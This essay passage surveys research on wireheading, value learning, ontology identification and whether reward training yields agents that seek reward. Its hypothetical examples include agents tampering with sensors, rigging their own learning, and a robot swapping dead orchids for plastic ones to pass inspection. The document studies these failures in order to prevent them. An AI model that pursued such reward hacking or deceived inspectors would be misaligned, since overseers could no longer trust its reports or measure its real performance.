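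This agent still wireheads. In the paper's chess example, the agent can steer the game into either a neutral position or a lost one, and it can also reset its sensor. It considers two utility functions, both of which give the neutral position 0. It assigns probability 2/3 to the correct one, which gives a loss −1, and 1/3 to the other, which gives a loss 1.

If the agent loses on purpose and makes its sensor report 1, it will become certain that losing is good, because only the second function gives a loss the value 1. It will then value the lost position at 1, while the neutral position is worth 0, so it chooses to lose.

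| Action | Reward the agent expects to receive | Score without a constraint | Meets the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | 0 | yes |
| loss, honest sensor | −1 (probability 2/3) or 1 (probability 1/3) | −1/3 | yes |
| loss, sensor swaps 1 and −1 | 1 (probability 2/3) or −1 (probability 1/3) | 1/3 | no |
| loss, sensor always reports 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

The scores in the third column equal the average rewards in the second. After receiving r in state s, the agent keeps only the candidates that give s the value r, so it will always think that s is worth r. An unconstrained value learner therefore ranks its actions the same way a reward agent does, although its stated goal is different. It has the same fault as the future-estimate rule, because it scores its actions now by a belief that it knows it will itself have produced.

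### The consistency constraint

Everitt and Hutter's remedy uses the agent's own predictions. The agent has two ways to predict its reward in a state. B(r | s) is the probability that it will actually receive r, taking account of anything it has done to the sensor. C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility function gives s the value r. With an honest sensor, the two should match. The constraint allows an action only if

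B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might produce.

If the agent fixes its sensor at 1 and loses, B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while C assigns it only 1/3, so the constraint rules out the action. The agent can still lose without tampering, but that scores −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position, which scores 0. The designers don't have to list the ways the agent could tamper with its sensor, or be able to tell from its internal state whether it has done so.

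Everitt and Hutter say that two other kinds of tampering, swapping 1 with −1 and fixing the sensor at 0, also meet the constraint here. By their definition, this is true in the neutral position, where the true reward is certain to be 0, but not in the lost position. This matters because an agent that could swap the rewards would score 1/3 for losing, and would again lose on purpose.

To see why the constraint works in general, take the average of the agent's later probabilities for a candidate u in some state s:

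Σᵣ B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) = Σᵣ C(r | s) × [C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)] = C(u) × Σᵣ C(r | s, u) = C(u)

The first step replaces B with C, as the constraint permits, and applies Bayes' rule. The factor C(r | s) then cancels, and the remaining probabilities add up to 1. So the agent can't expect its action to make any candidate more probable on average, and the value of an action reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

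The agent now maximises utility as it currently understands it, rather than the reward it receives. It can still learn from what it observes, just as seeing milk in the fridge should make you more confident that there is milk inside, though deciding to look shouldn't. Everitt and Hutter compare self-delusion to opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

The principle comes from Armstrong's 2015 paper on agents that manipulate their own value learning. He solves the problem fully for agents with probability distributions over utility functions, but notes that nobody yet knows how to build general agents of this kind.

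If the agent maximised its current average of the candidates and updated that average after each reward, each update would change its goal, so it would have the usual reason to stop itself from learning. Everitt and Hutter's agent instead plans to use what it will learn, and the constraint prevents it from choosing what it learns.

They compare the options as follows.

| Agent | Easy to control? | Avoids wireheading? | What the designers must specify |
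|---|---|---|---|
| reward agent | yes | no | nothing further |
| utility agent | no | yes | a utility function over states |
| value learner in general | depends | depends | how observations bear on the candidate utility functions |
| value learner with the constraint | yes | yes | a prior probability for each candidate |

The last row looks better than it is because the prior must agree with the agent's predictions in every honest state. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to ensure this robustly.

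### Twenty states and one decision

They tested the constraint in a toy world with 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four sensor settings. The sensor could report the true reward, reverse its sign, always report −3, or always report 3. True rewards ran from −3 to 3, there were ten candidate utility functions, and an agent could go directly to any state.

The reward agent always chose a state in which the sensor reported 3. The constrained agent first had to work out its prior for the ten candidates. It did this very accurately, using its reward predictions in two states that the experimenters knew to be honest. It then chose among the actions that met the constraint. Under most experimental settings, these actions led only to states with honest sensors.

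This is a useful but easy test of the algebra. The agent knew exactly where each action led, and the experimenters picked the two honest states well. In a realistic system, someone would have to find enough honest states to determine the prior, and the true utility function might not be among the candidates.

The theory also assumes that the sensor stays accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. Everitt and Hutter defend this on the grounds that tampering usually takes effort, so an agent with nothing to gain from it is unlikely to do it. But the constraint doesn't rule out every faulty sensor. In the neutral chess position, a sensor stuck at 0 gives the same reading as an accurate one. An agent could break its sensor this way by accident, or somebody else could break it.

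The earlier counterexample can also apply to a value learner. If one of its candidates is "whatever the sensor reports is good", no reward, honest or not, can count against that candidate. Everitt and Hutter's theorem about sensors covers a value learner only if none of its candidates depends on the sensor, though they suggest that a low enough prior for candidates that do might also keep the agent from tampering.

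Finally, their agent acts once and receives one reward. An agent with a longer life can decide whether and when to learn. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, simulate a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent says. Collecting money is worth 10 to a banker, collecting a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and every step subtracts 0.1 from the total. Until the child asks the parent, it gives each career a weight of one half.

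In one version, the child knows that both parents would say "doctor". Asking would get it at most 1, so it takes the money without asking and credits itself with 10/2 − 0.1 = 4.9, even though that choice is worth −0.1 by the standard its parents would have given it. In another version, the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor". It makes a pointless trip to ask its mother before taking the money, because the banker's goal gets its full weight only after the child hears her answer.

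Armstrong and colleagues show that a learning process can still go badly wrong when nothing the agent does can shift its goal on average. They call such a process "unriggable". Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can press a button that reverses its goal but not its side. Whether or not it presses the button, it has an even chance of wanting white to win, so its goal doesn't shift on average. But it will press the button, because it will then want its own side to lose, which is much easier to achieve than a win.

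Everitt and Hutter's constraint is stricter because it must hold in every state that an action might produce. They ask whether it could hold only on average across those states, but the coin example suggests that relaxing it this way would be dangerous.

Armstrong and his co-authors propose a stronger requirement: the correct goal must be a fact about the environment that the agent can discover but not influence. An agent told to maximise "the reward that was written in this envelope an hour ago" meets this requirement. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own reward. Referring to what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on solves this problem, because what the agent writes is no evidence of that.

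This protection makes the agent harder to correct. If people can change the learning process while the agent is running, the agent can almost certainly steer it. The designers therefore have to decide a lot in advance, including exactly what counts as asking a parent.

### AIXI without rewards

AIXI normally seeks reward, and *From AGI to ASI* still presents it that way in 2026, with the reward function as one more thing that AIXI is uncertain about. In principle, it takes only a small change to make AIXI care about hidden facts. Each program q that fits AIXI's observations describes a whole environment, including the parts AIXI can't see, so we can replace the rewards in its formula with a utility U for what happens in that environment:

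V(plan) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × U(q, plan)

where ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. Suppose two programs predict the same pictures of an orchid forever. In the first, which is 10 bits long, the orchid is alive, and in the second, which is 12 bits long, it is plastic. The shorter program has four times the weight. If a living orchid is worth 10 and a plastic one 0, the average is (4 × 10 + 1 × 0)/5 = 8. AIXI would then prefer a plan that made the living orchid more likely, even if the pictures stayed the same. But somebody would have to define U for every possible program, and most programs have no part labelled "orchid".

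Wyeth and Hutter (2025) develop a different and more mathematically rigorous generalisation in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, partly because a reward-maximising AIXI would arguably seek power against its creators' interests, whatever rewards the creators chose to give it. They let AIXI have any continuous utility function over its histories of actions and observations. Continuity roughly means that events very late in a history can make only a small difference to its utility.

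Without continuity, an agent may have no best plan. Suppose it can press a button once, and pressing at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better. But an agent that always waits never presses and gets 0.

Histories of actions and observations don't include hidden facts, but a utility function over them can still express a concern for the orchid if it gives each history the average utility of the environments that fit it, as in Hibbard's second step. The history of orchid pictures would then get 8. Wyeth and Hutter's definition also allows a function that gives the same history 10 because the pictures are pretty. Their framework therefore allows agents that value outcomes and agents that value observations, depending on how the utility function is written.

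Wyeth and Hutter also had to interpret the shortfall in AIXI's probabilities, which can sum to less than one because some of its programs stop producing observations. Martin and colleagues treated the shortfall as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter find it just as natural to treat it as ignorance, and they consider an agent that assumes the worst about whatever it can't predict.

The two interpretations can lead to different choices. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 2, but each press has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a weight of 2^(−t), so pressing the first button forever is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1. If ending means death, and so no further reward, pressing the second forever is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, and the agent prefers the first.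 If ending means only that the agent can't predict what follows, the worst it has to assume is a reward of 1 at every step from then on, the lowest reward in this example. The second button is then worth 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, and the agent prefers it.

Under either interpretation, an agent that values orchids should still care about what happens after its last observation. If the robot dies holding up a falling rock, the orchid underneath may live for years. Wyeth and Hutter's most general definition allows for this because designers can assign any utility to a history that stops, including a high utility to one that ends in a rescue. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, Wyeth says that he doesn't imagine it is easy to write a utility function for AIXI that is both safe and useful, and that the paper doesn't tackle that problem directly.

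## What the utility function refers to when the model changes

Hibbard's agent searches its world model for something that matches a description, such as "a living orchid", and then works to bring that about. But its model will improve, and the better model may contain nothing that matches in the same way. Any agent that values the world therefore has to translate its values into each new model. An agent that values only its observations never has this problem, because it can still recognize the same camera images whatever it learns about physics.

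### Diamonds before and after nuclear physics

The essay *ontology identification* discusses the problem of programming a machine to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. An ontology here is the set of things that exist according to a model. Diamond makes a good test because its definition seems precise. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

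Suppose the programmers know about atoms but have never heard of nuclei. In the machine's model, every atom is a basic object with a type number and a list of the atoms it bonds to. Carbon is type 6. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.

Then the machine learns from experiments that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Its new model has no basic objects of type 6, so the old utility function assigns 0 to every state in that model. The world's diamonds still exist, and the machine now knows better how to make more, but making them no longer raises its score.

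If the machine still gives the atomic theory a tiny chance, it won't simply stop working. Let p be the probability that the universe consists of nuclei and electrons, which the machine can't affect. An action a is then worth

EU(a) = p × 0 + (1 − p) × E[diamonds | a, atomic universe]

The first term is 0 for every action, so the machine chooses as if p were 0. Even if p is 99.9999 percent, it will give up a mountain of diamond in the likely universe for one more crystal in the unlikely one.

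If the machine can consider only universes whose basic parts are atoms, its simplest explanation of the nuclear experiments is an enormous computer, built from such atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and controls the machine's camera. The machine would then have concluded, in effect, that it was in an experience machine, and it would try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer.

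A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. *Ontology identification* calls this step "utility rebinding" and treats a general rule for it as an open problem. Carbon-14, for example, has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two more neutrons. Suppose the agent can make either 5 tonnes of carbon-14 diamond or 3 tonnes of ordinary diamond. If carbon-14 counts as carbon, it should make the carbon-14 diamond, and if not, the ordinary diamond. Counting carbon-14 and excluding it are both consistent with the original utility function in every case the programmers had in mind.

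The essay compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People who value persons learn that minds have parts, some of which chimpanzees share. Anyone who then redefines "person" in terms of brain regions has also decided how much chimpanzees matter, perhaps without noticing.

A machine could run into this problem long before it discovered any new physics, just by finding a more efficient way to represent what it already knew. A practical agent would think about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, and its utility function would have to make sense at both levels. It could ask its programmers about doubtful cases, but it would first have to identify the programmers in its new model. If its old model described programmers as things made of basic carbon atoms, and its new model treated carbon atoms as made of smaller parts, it might conclude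 that it had no programmers.

### Translating an old utility function

Peter de Blanc, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), proposed a way to automatically rebind an agent's utility function to a new model. His models have a finite number of hidden states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state, and each state determines the probability of each observation. The agent has a utility function U₀ on the states of its old model but now believes a new model.

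His method constructs a map φ from the new model to the old. For each new state s, φ gives a probability φ(t | s) to each old state t that s might correspond to. The new utility function is then an average:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U₀(t)

To choose φ, de Blanc also constructs a second map, ψ, from the old model to the new, and makes the two models simulate each other as closely as possible. Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the tables of probabilities for moving between states after action x in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ be their tables of probabilities for observations. He looks for the maps that minimise

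Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where D measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and is 0 when they match. The first term tests a round trip. Start in a new state, translate it into the old model, take action x there, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The second term compares the observations, and the other two repeat both tests in the opposite direction.

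De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four places, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five places. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found this map as its best result:

| Place in the new model | Matching place in the old model | New utility |
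|---|---|---|
| left end | left end | 0 |
| second | second | 0 |
| middle | second or third, about 50 percent each | 0 |
| fourth | third | 0 |
| right end | right end | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as it should. But if it had wanted to stand in the second place, the new second place would be worth 1 and the middle about 0.5. There is no fact about whether the middle is "really" the second place, yet the agent values it as if there were one and the odds were even. Averaging treats the agent's uncertainty about what its goal means as uncertainty about where it is. For this reason, *ontology identification* recommends asking the programmers about ambiguous matches instead of maximising a mixture of them.

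Colthurst (2013) raised a different worry. If the new model divides each old position into ten finer ones, the translated utility may stay level across each group of ten and then jump. An agent would then have no reason to move from the first fine position to the tenth, but a strong reason to move one further. One reply is that φ works with probabilities, which can shift gradually from one old position to the next and so smooth out the jumps.

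De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to finite models, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and movements stay the same.

The method also has trouble with the hidden facts that matter most here. Suppose the old and new models each have two states, "loyal friend" and "perfect fraud". Both states always look loyal, and neither ever turns into the other. One translation matches loyal with loyal, and another matches loyal with fraud. Both have a mismatch of 0, because the method compares only how states behave. A woman who assigns a utility of 10 to the loyal friend and 2 to the perfect fraud could therefore prefer the fraud after the translation. The states must behave differently for the method to tell them apart, but they can still look identical to her. For example, the method could distinguish them if loyal friends sometimes turned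 into frauds and frauds never reformed.

### The pointers problem

The same difficulty arises when one mind tries to learn what another wants. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI researcher John Wentworth (2020) imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place somewhere obscure. The pictures don't show it, so he ranks that world equal to a peaceful one. But he ranks a world low when its pictures include news broadcasts showing mass graves. From these rankings, the AI may conclude that he prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

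He wants there to be no genocide, whether or not he hears of one. In statistical terms, "a genocide is taking place" is a latent variable in his model of the world, which he infers but never observes directly. Most of what people value is like this. For example, a man may hope that someone who vanished ten years ago is living happily, though he may never find out.

Latent variables belong to a model, and the model may be wrong. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy, and it isn't enough for him to believe they are. If an AI's model correctly contains no ghosts, nothing in it corresponds to what he values. If the AI uses his model instead, it will also adopt his other mistakes. The pointers problem is how to determine which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model.

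Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't solve this. He can't foresee everything an action will do, and some actions may not fit into his model at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit into a medieval farmer's. Watching what he does helps only a little, because we can't learn from his choices how much he values the happiness of people he can't affect.

Wentworth calls talk of his values "actually being satisfied" a type error, since the values make sense only inside the model. That seems too strong. "The ghosts are happy" is false if there are no ghosts, and someone who learns this can understand that he won't get what he wanted, just as the botanist would if the last orchid had died before she was born. By contrast, nothing the diamond machine valued has turned out to be missing. The machine needs a new description of something that was there all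 along. A utility function written in the old vocabulary doesn't show whether what it refers to is missing or just needs a new description.

Often the old concept only partly fits the new model. Suppose a botanist assigns 10 points to a rare orchid's survival and 0 to its extinction, and then learns that the orchid is really two species that look alike. If one dies out and the other flourishes, her utility function doesn't determine whether the orchid has survived, because she never considered this case. She could settle it by asking herself why she cared. If she loved how the orchids looked on the hillside, one species may be enough, but if she hated to see a lineage end, she has lost something. Her reasons can extend her utility function to cases it doesn't cover, but an AI that has only the numbers can't use those reasons.

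### Concepts that carry over

In practice, people with very different theories usually manage to talk about the same trees. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which this must happen. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with completely different latent variables.

Let the two parts be well-separated portions of a gas that has settled to an even temperature, and let Alice's latent variable be the temperature. It meets two conditions:

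- Mediation: once Alice knows the temperature, the details of one portion tell her nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: she can work out the temperature from either portion alone.

Bob may never have heard of temperature, but his latent variables also have to account for everything that links the two portions. That includes the temperature, because each portion alone reveals it. Bob's variables must therefore determine the temperature, so there is some formula that turns his concepts into hers.

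The conditions are also necessary if the guarantee must hold for any concepts Bob might use. Bob could use the complete description of either portion as his latent variable, since each trivially accounts for the link between the two portions. Alice's variable is sure to follow from his in both cases only if each portion on its own determines it.

The results hold despite small errors. In one of the paper's examples, Carol tosses a biased coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then repeats the process. The two batches nearly always give the same result, unless the coin is very close to fair. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the theorem shows that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about her result, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

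This is encouraging for some goals. De Blanc introduced his problem with an agent that wants to keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts a quantum model without atoms, it seems to lose its goal. If temperature meets the two conditions, the agent can recover it from any new model that explains the same portions of gas. Diamond is also a promising candidate, since either half of a stone is enough to identify what the stone is.

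Not every goal will have such a variable, and Wentworth and Lorell note that for some pairs of observables none exists. Their theorem shows that a translation is possible, but the agents still have to find it. The agents also can't use the theorem to decide whether carbon-14 diamonds are worth making, because that depends on how much to value something they both already understand.

A friend's loyalty may do better here than it did under de Blanc's method. If the two parts of the world are the woman's own observations in March and in April, and a fraud would look the same to her as a loyal friend in both months, neither part reveals his loyalty and the redundancy condition fails. But the parts could instead be his private letters from March and April. Either month's letters might show whether he is loyal even if she never reads them, so a person's concept can refer to something real through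 evidence she hasn't seen and never will.

### Must utility be a function of complete worlds?

These problems look worst if an agent's utility function takes complete physical descriptions of the universe as its input. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues that it doesn't have to. He rejects what he calls "reductive utility", which assumes that possible outcomes are complete physical configurations of the universe, that utility is a function of these configurations, and that a computer could calculate that function.

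The first two assumptions require a lot of the utility function. If the world consists of quarks and a woman values beauty, her utility function must contain a beauty detector that works on quarks, and the detector must be rebuilt whenever her model of physics changes. The assumptions also imply that once she knows every physical fact, she can't be unsure how good the world is. Yet the diamond machine could know the position of every nucleus and still be unsure whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts.

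Demski shows that the third assumption is more restrictive than it looks. It seems harmless because an agent presumably has to calculate its utility in order to use it. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. We can write a world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and a 0 on every other day. A program could search the string for a 1 and return 10 when it found one, but if the string is all zeros, it will search forever and never return −10.

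No cleverer program can avoid this. If a program could calculate the utility of any world to within 1 point, then given the string of all zeros, it would have to stop after reading some finite number n of digits and return a number close to −10. Given a string of n zeros followed by a 1, it would read the same n digits and return the same answer, but the true utility is 10.

So any utility function that a computer can calculate has the continuity that Wyeth and Hutter require, which limits how much very late events can matter. They also note that an agent often has no best policy for bringing about an event that no finite stretch of history can settle. The wish for the botanist's orchid to last forever is an example if time has no end, because she could one day learn that it was extinct but could never see proof that it would always survive. She could avoid the problem by caring less about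 later years. If the orchid's survival in year t is worth 10 × 2^(−t), its survival in all the years after the tenth is worth less than 0.01 in total.

Demski prefers to drop the assumption that utility is a function of worlds. Following Jeffrey and Bolker, he assigns expected values directly to events, meaning propositions the agent can think about. These values must obey Jeffrey's averaging formula, but the theory does not require complete worlds to exist. Tables, chairs and quarks then have equal standing, since the agent infers all of them from experience.

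The button causes no trouble for such an agent. Suppose it starts with a 1/2 probability that it will never press, and divides the other half among the days, giving day t a probability of ½ × 2^(−t). If n days have gone by without a press, the probability that it will ever press is

½ × 2^(−n) / (½ × 2^(−n) + ½) = 1/(1 + 2ⁿ)

and if this probability is q, its expected utility is 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10.

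| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |

The agent can calculate every number in the table without inspecting an infinite string. Pressing now is worth 10, so the agent presses now.

It may do worse if waiting has some benefit. Suppose each day's delay is worth 0.01, and the agent is 99.99 percent sure that it will eventually press. Waiting is then worth 0.01 + 0.9999 × 10 − 0.0001 × 10 = 10.008, slightly more than pressing. If the agent is just as confident tomorrow, it will wait again. Demski bases his own version on logical induction, a theory of how to update beliefs, including mathematical ones, so that they are hard to exploit through bets. He admits that such an agent could put off pressing forever while still believing that it would eventually press, and that its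 beliefs would be coherent.

### A review of the alternative

A review published with Demski's essay agrees that changes of ontology are a real problem but argues that his alternative isn't enough to solve it, because he doesn't say what language the propositions are in or how the agent should revise the values it assigns them as it learns. The review also considers the alternative unnecessary, because another theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, offers a solution that keeps the utility function. This solution replaces ordinary expectations with ones suited to an agent that can't settle on a single probability distribution. The reviewer grants that it has caveats too.

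The diamond machine shows why the first criticism is fair. Suppose the machine values "this stone is diamond" at 10, and then learns that 10 percent of diamonds consist of carbon-14. If the value of "diamond" is to stay at 10, the values of the two sorts must satisfy

0.9 × v(ordinary) + 0.1 × v(carbon-14) = 10

The machine could value ordinary diamond and carbon-14 diamond at 10 each, or value ordinary diamond at about 11.1 and carbon-14 diamond at 0. Both valuations are coherent, so keeping "diamond" as a basic concept preserves the machine's goal but doesn't determine how to refine it.

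The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs utility functions that a computer can't calculate, and shows that expected values can be just as hard to calculate. Suppose someone writes a random computer program by tossing a fair coin for each bit of its code, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. Anyone can check a given day by running the program. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no computer can calculate to arbitrary precision. If programs with a total probability of 0.3 have halted so far, the expected utility is at least 20 × 0.3 − 10 = −4. Running the programs for longer can raise this lower limit, but there is no general method for calculating how much further it will rise.

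In a later comment, Demski concedes that he had "set up a false dichotomy for illustration". One can drop the computability requirement and keep complete worlds, or keep the requirement and start from events. He also credits Jeffrey with most of the essay's insights.

None of this makes it incoherent to value the truth. The woman who wants a loyal friend gave values to four propositions, none of which was a complete description of the universe. She can rank "he is loyal and seems so" above "he is disloyal but seems loyal" even if complete worlds don't exist or no computer could evaluate one. Demski's argument defeats one way of modelling her preference. If anything, a model that starts from events suits her better, because people had preferences about loyalty long before they had a theory of quarks. She still has the unsolved problem of how to extend her values when her concepts turn out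 to be too coarse. A person who values only pleasure will face the same problem if neuroscientists find that pleasure is two things.

### Goals in an agent that is part of its world

An agent that is part of the world it models has to find both itself and its diamonds in the new ontology. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes a step in this direction with a framework in which the agent predicts its own actions together with what it will perceive. Its beliefs about itself and about the world therefore depend on each other, and it can use what it knows about itself to predict others. Standard AIXI, by contrast, treats its own policy as outside the environment.

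Better predictions of percepts and actions improve the agent's beliefs, but they don't by themselves identify which hidden part of the world is an orchid. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a percept still consists of an observation and a reward. A reward keeps its meaning when the model changes for the same reason a camera image does, and it has the same drawback when used as a goal.

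A more radical way to fit goals into a self-predicting agent is to treat the goals as predictions. In active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, an agent expects to get what it wants and acts to make that expectation come true. Suppose a robot thinks an orchid has a 40 percent chance of surviving if the robot tends it and no chance otherwise, and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it will tend the orchid. The orchid's overall chance of surviving is therefore 20 percent. If we give the robot the goal by fixing this last belief at 30 percent, it can make its beliefs consistent by becoming 75 percent likely to tend the orchid.

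But if we fix the belief at 60 percent, tending can't justify it, since even if the robot is certain to tend the orchid, the probability is only 40 percent. The robot can make its beliefs consistent only by overrating its skill as a gardener or believing something else that is false. These false beliefs would act as a small experience machine. To prevent this, its designers would have to let the goal change only beliefs that the robot can make true by acting, such as whether it will tend the orchid, and leave the rest to the evidence.

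### What would be true inside the machine?

The experience machine raises the question of reference in its original form, because its user keeps saying "orchid", "novel" and "friend" in a world with a different ontology. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual objects are real. On his view, a virtual orchid is a digital object, a pattern of bits in a computer that can affect other things, including the people who look at it. If he is right, the botanist in the tank is looking at a real digital object.

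But that doesn't mean she is looking at a plant. She wanted a certain species of plant to survive, and a real digital object is no more a member of that species than a real painting of an orchid is. So whether Chalmers's claim helps depends on the proposition. The table uses the meaning each proposition has for a user before she enters, and compares Nozick's scripted tank with a virtual world where many people are present and choose what to do.

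| Proposition | Scripted tank | Shared virtual world |
|---|---|---|
| "There is an orchid in front of me" | false | false |
| "I wrote a novel" | probably false | true if she chose the words |
| "My friend loves me" | false unless the simulated friend has a mind and loves her | true if the friend is another user who loves her |
| "The wild orchid has survived" | depends on the hillside outside | depends on the hillside outside |

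The novel is the most complicated case. A novel is a sequence of words and needs no paper, so one that exists only in the machine's computer could be as real as one on a laptop. It is less clear who wrote it, or whether anyone did. If the electrodes give her the feeling of writing brilliant sentences without supplying any sentences, there is no novel. If they plant each sentence in her mind, somebody else wrote the novel. If they supply only a desk and a quiet afternoon and leave the rest to her, she really has written a novel, though the reviews are fake. Chalmers similarly distinguishes virtual reality from Nozick's machine because users of virtual reality make real choices, while Nozick's user follows a script.

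"My friend loves me" is true only if the friend has a mind that feels love. The friend could have a digital body, since people already love each other through letters and screens. But if the friend were a program that produced all the signs of love and felt nothing, the proposition would be false, even though the program was real.

A woman who has spent her whole life in the machine would have learned the word "orchid" by looking at digital orchids, so it is natural to take her word to mean those. When she says "the orchid has survived", she may well be right. The botanist could have the same experiences beside her, say the same sentence, and be wrong.

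After twenty years in the tank, with no memory of any other hillside, the botanist may come to mean by "orchid" what the other woman means. If she scored the offer by what her words would mean then, entering would be worth 13 (10 for the digital orchid's survival and 3 for the pleasure), compared with 6 for staying. By what her words mean when she decides, entering is still worth 3. She should use her present meanings for the same reason she should use her present desires when a surgeon offers to change them. Otherwise, anyone could satisfy her by teaching her to call something else an orchid.

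A different botanist might have wanted only something beautiful to look after, whatever it was made of. She would lose nothing by moving to a digital hillside, as long as her care really helped the digital orchids. Her care would make no difference in the scripted tank, where the orchids would flower on schedule whatever she tried to do.

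## Training agents to pursue outcomes instead of signals

Suppose a robot's designers have settled what they mean by a living orchid and want to train the robot to protect one. Someone has to inspect the hillside, or a camera has to photograph it, and the training program receives a number based on that observation. Training can respond only to this number, not to the orchid's survival itself.

More accurate measurement doesn't remove the difficulty. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen, an AI safety researcher, imagines a magic box that always correctly displays how good the world is on a scale from 0 to 1. To train an AI with it, engineers would still have to point a camera at the box, convert the picture into a number and send that number to the AI's computer. The AI could then raise the number by improving the world, or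 by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

Researchers disagree about whether an AI trained this way would want to hold up the paper.

### Does training with rewards produce an agent that wants them?

AIXI predicts the reward from each plan and picks the plan with the most. Many systems that learn from rewards don't work like this. In a common method called policy gradients, the training program adjusts a network after each action so that rewarded actions become more likely. Take a robot with a single adjustable setting, z, that can only water the orchid or do nothing. It waters with probability

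p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and each time it does so, the training program replaces z with

z + α × r × (1 − p)

where r is the reward and α controls the size of the change. If z starts at 0, the robot waters half the time. With α at 1, a reward of 1 for watering raises z to 0.5 and p to 62 percent, and a second reward raises p to 71 percent. The reward appears in the rule that changes the robot but not in the rule by which the robot chooses. If the designers now stop sending rewards and switch off training, the robot will go on watering 71 percent of the time.

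Turner (2022) uses this distinction in *Reward is not the optimization target* to argue that training an agent with reward needn't make it value reward. Turner counts an agent as a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. The orchid example has four cases.

| | High reward | Low reward |
|---|---|---|
| Orchid lives | rewarded success | unrewarded success |
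| Orchid dies | rewarded failure | unrewarded failure |

A reward optimizer would rather fail and be rewarded than succeed without reward. If the measurements are accurate throughout training, neither case occurs, so we can't tell from the robot's record which it would choose. The example of the woman with the loyal friend has the same difficulty, since we can learn what she values only from cases where appearance and fact differ.

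Turner thinks the robot will more likely end up valuing something like the task. A reward strengthens the computations that led to it. When a robot puts trash in a bin, its network is presumably processing trash, so the reward strengthens a tendency to grab visible trash. The robot could instead have been calculating that tidying leads to reward, but Turner sees no more reason to expect this than to expect a robot trained in a blue room to tidy for the sake of blue walls. Once the robot wants trash in bins, it has the realistic agent's reason not to press a reward button that would change what it wants.

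Turner argues that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without making them care about reward. Evolution selected for spreading one's genes, but people mostly care about other things. Selection for reward also favours agents that pursue whatever reliably accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training equally favours agents that seek red objects and agents that seek reward.

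Mathematicians have proved that some learning methods eventually find the behaviour with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the agent explores thoroughly. A person who explored that thoroughly would eventually travel across the world to take cocaine, and a robot that tried every possible action would soon wreck itself.

Turner has since limited the essay's claims to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world. The essay also doesn't analyse language models. These learn from a vast amount of text before they receive any rewards, so they may already have a concept of reward that training could strengthen. This makes the comparison with blue walls less convincing.

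### Why a capable agent might seek reward anyway

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replied to Turner that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world would usually get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Suppose a robot that tries to keep orchids alive succeeds 90 percent of the time, and that half of its failures would pass inspection if it replaced the dead orchid with a plastic one. Its average reward is 0.9. A robot that aims at reward also looks after the orchids, but it replaces dead ones with plastic when that would pass inspection, so it averages 0.95 and training will favour it.

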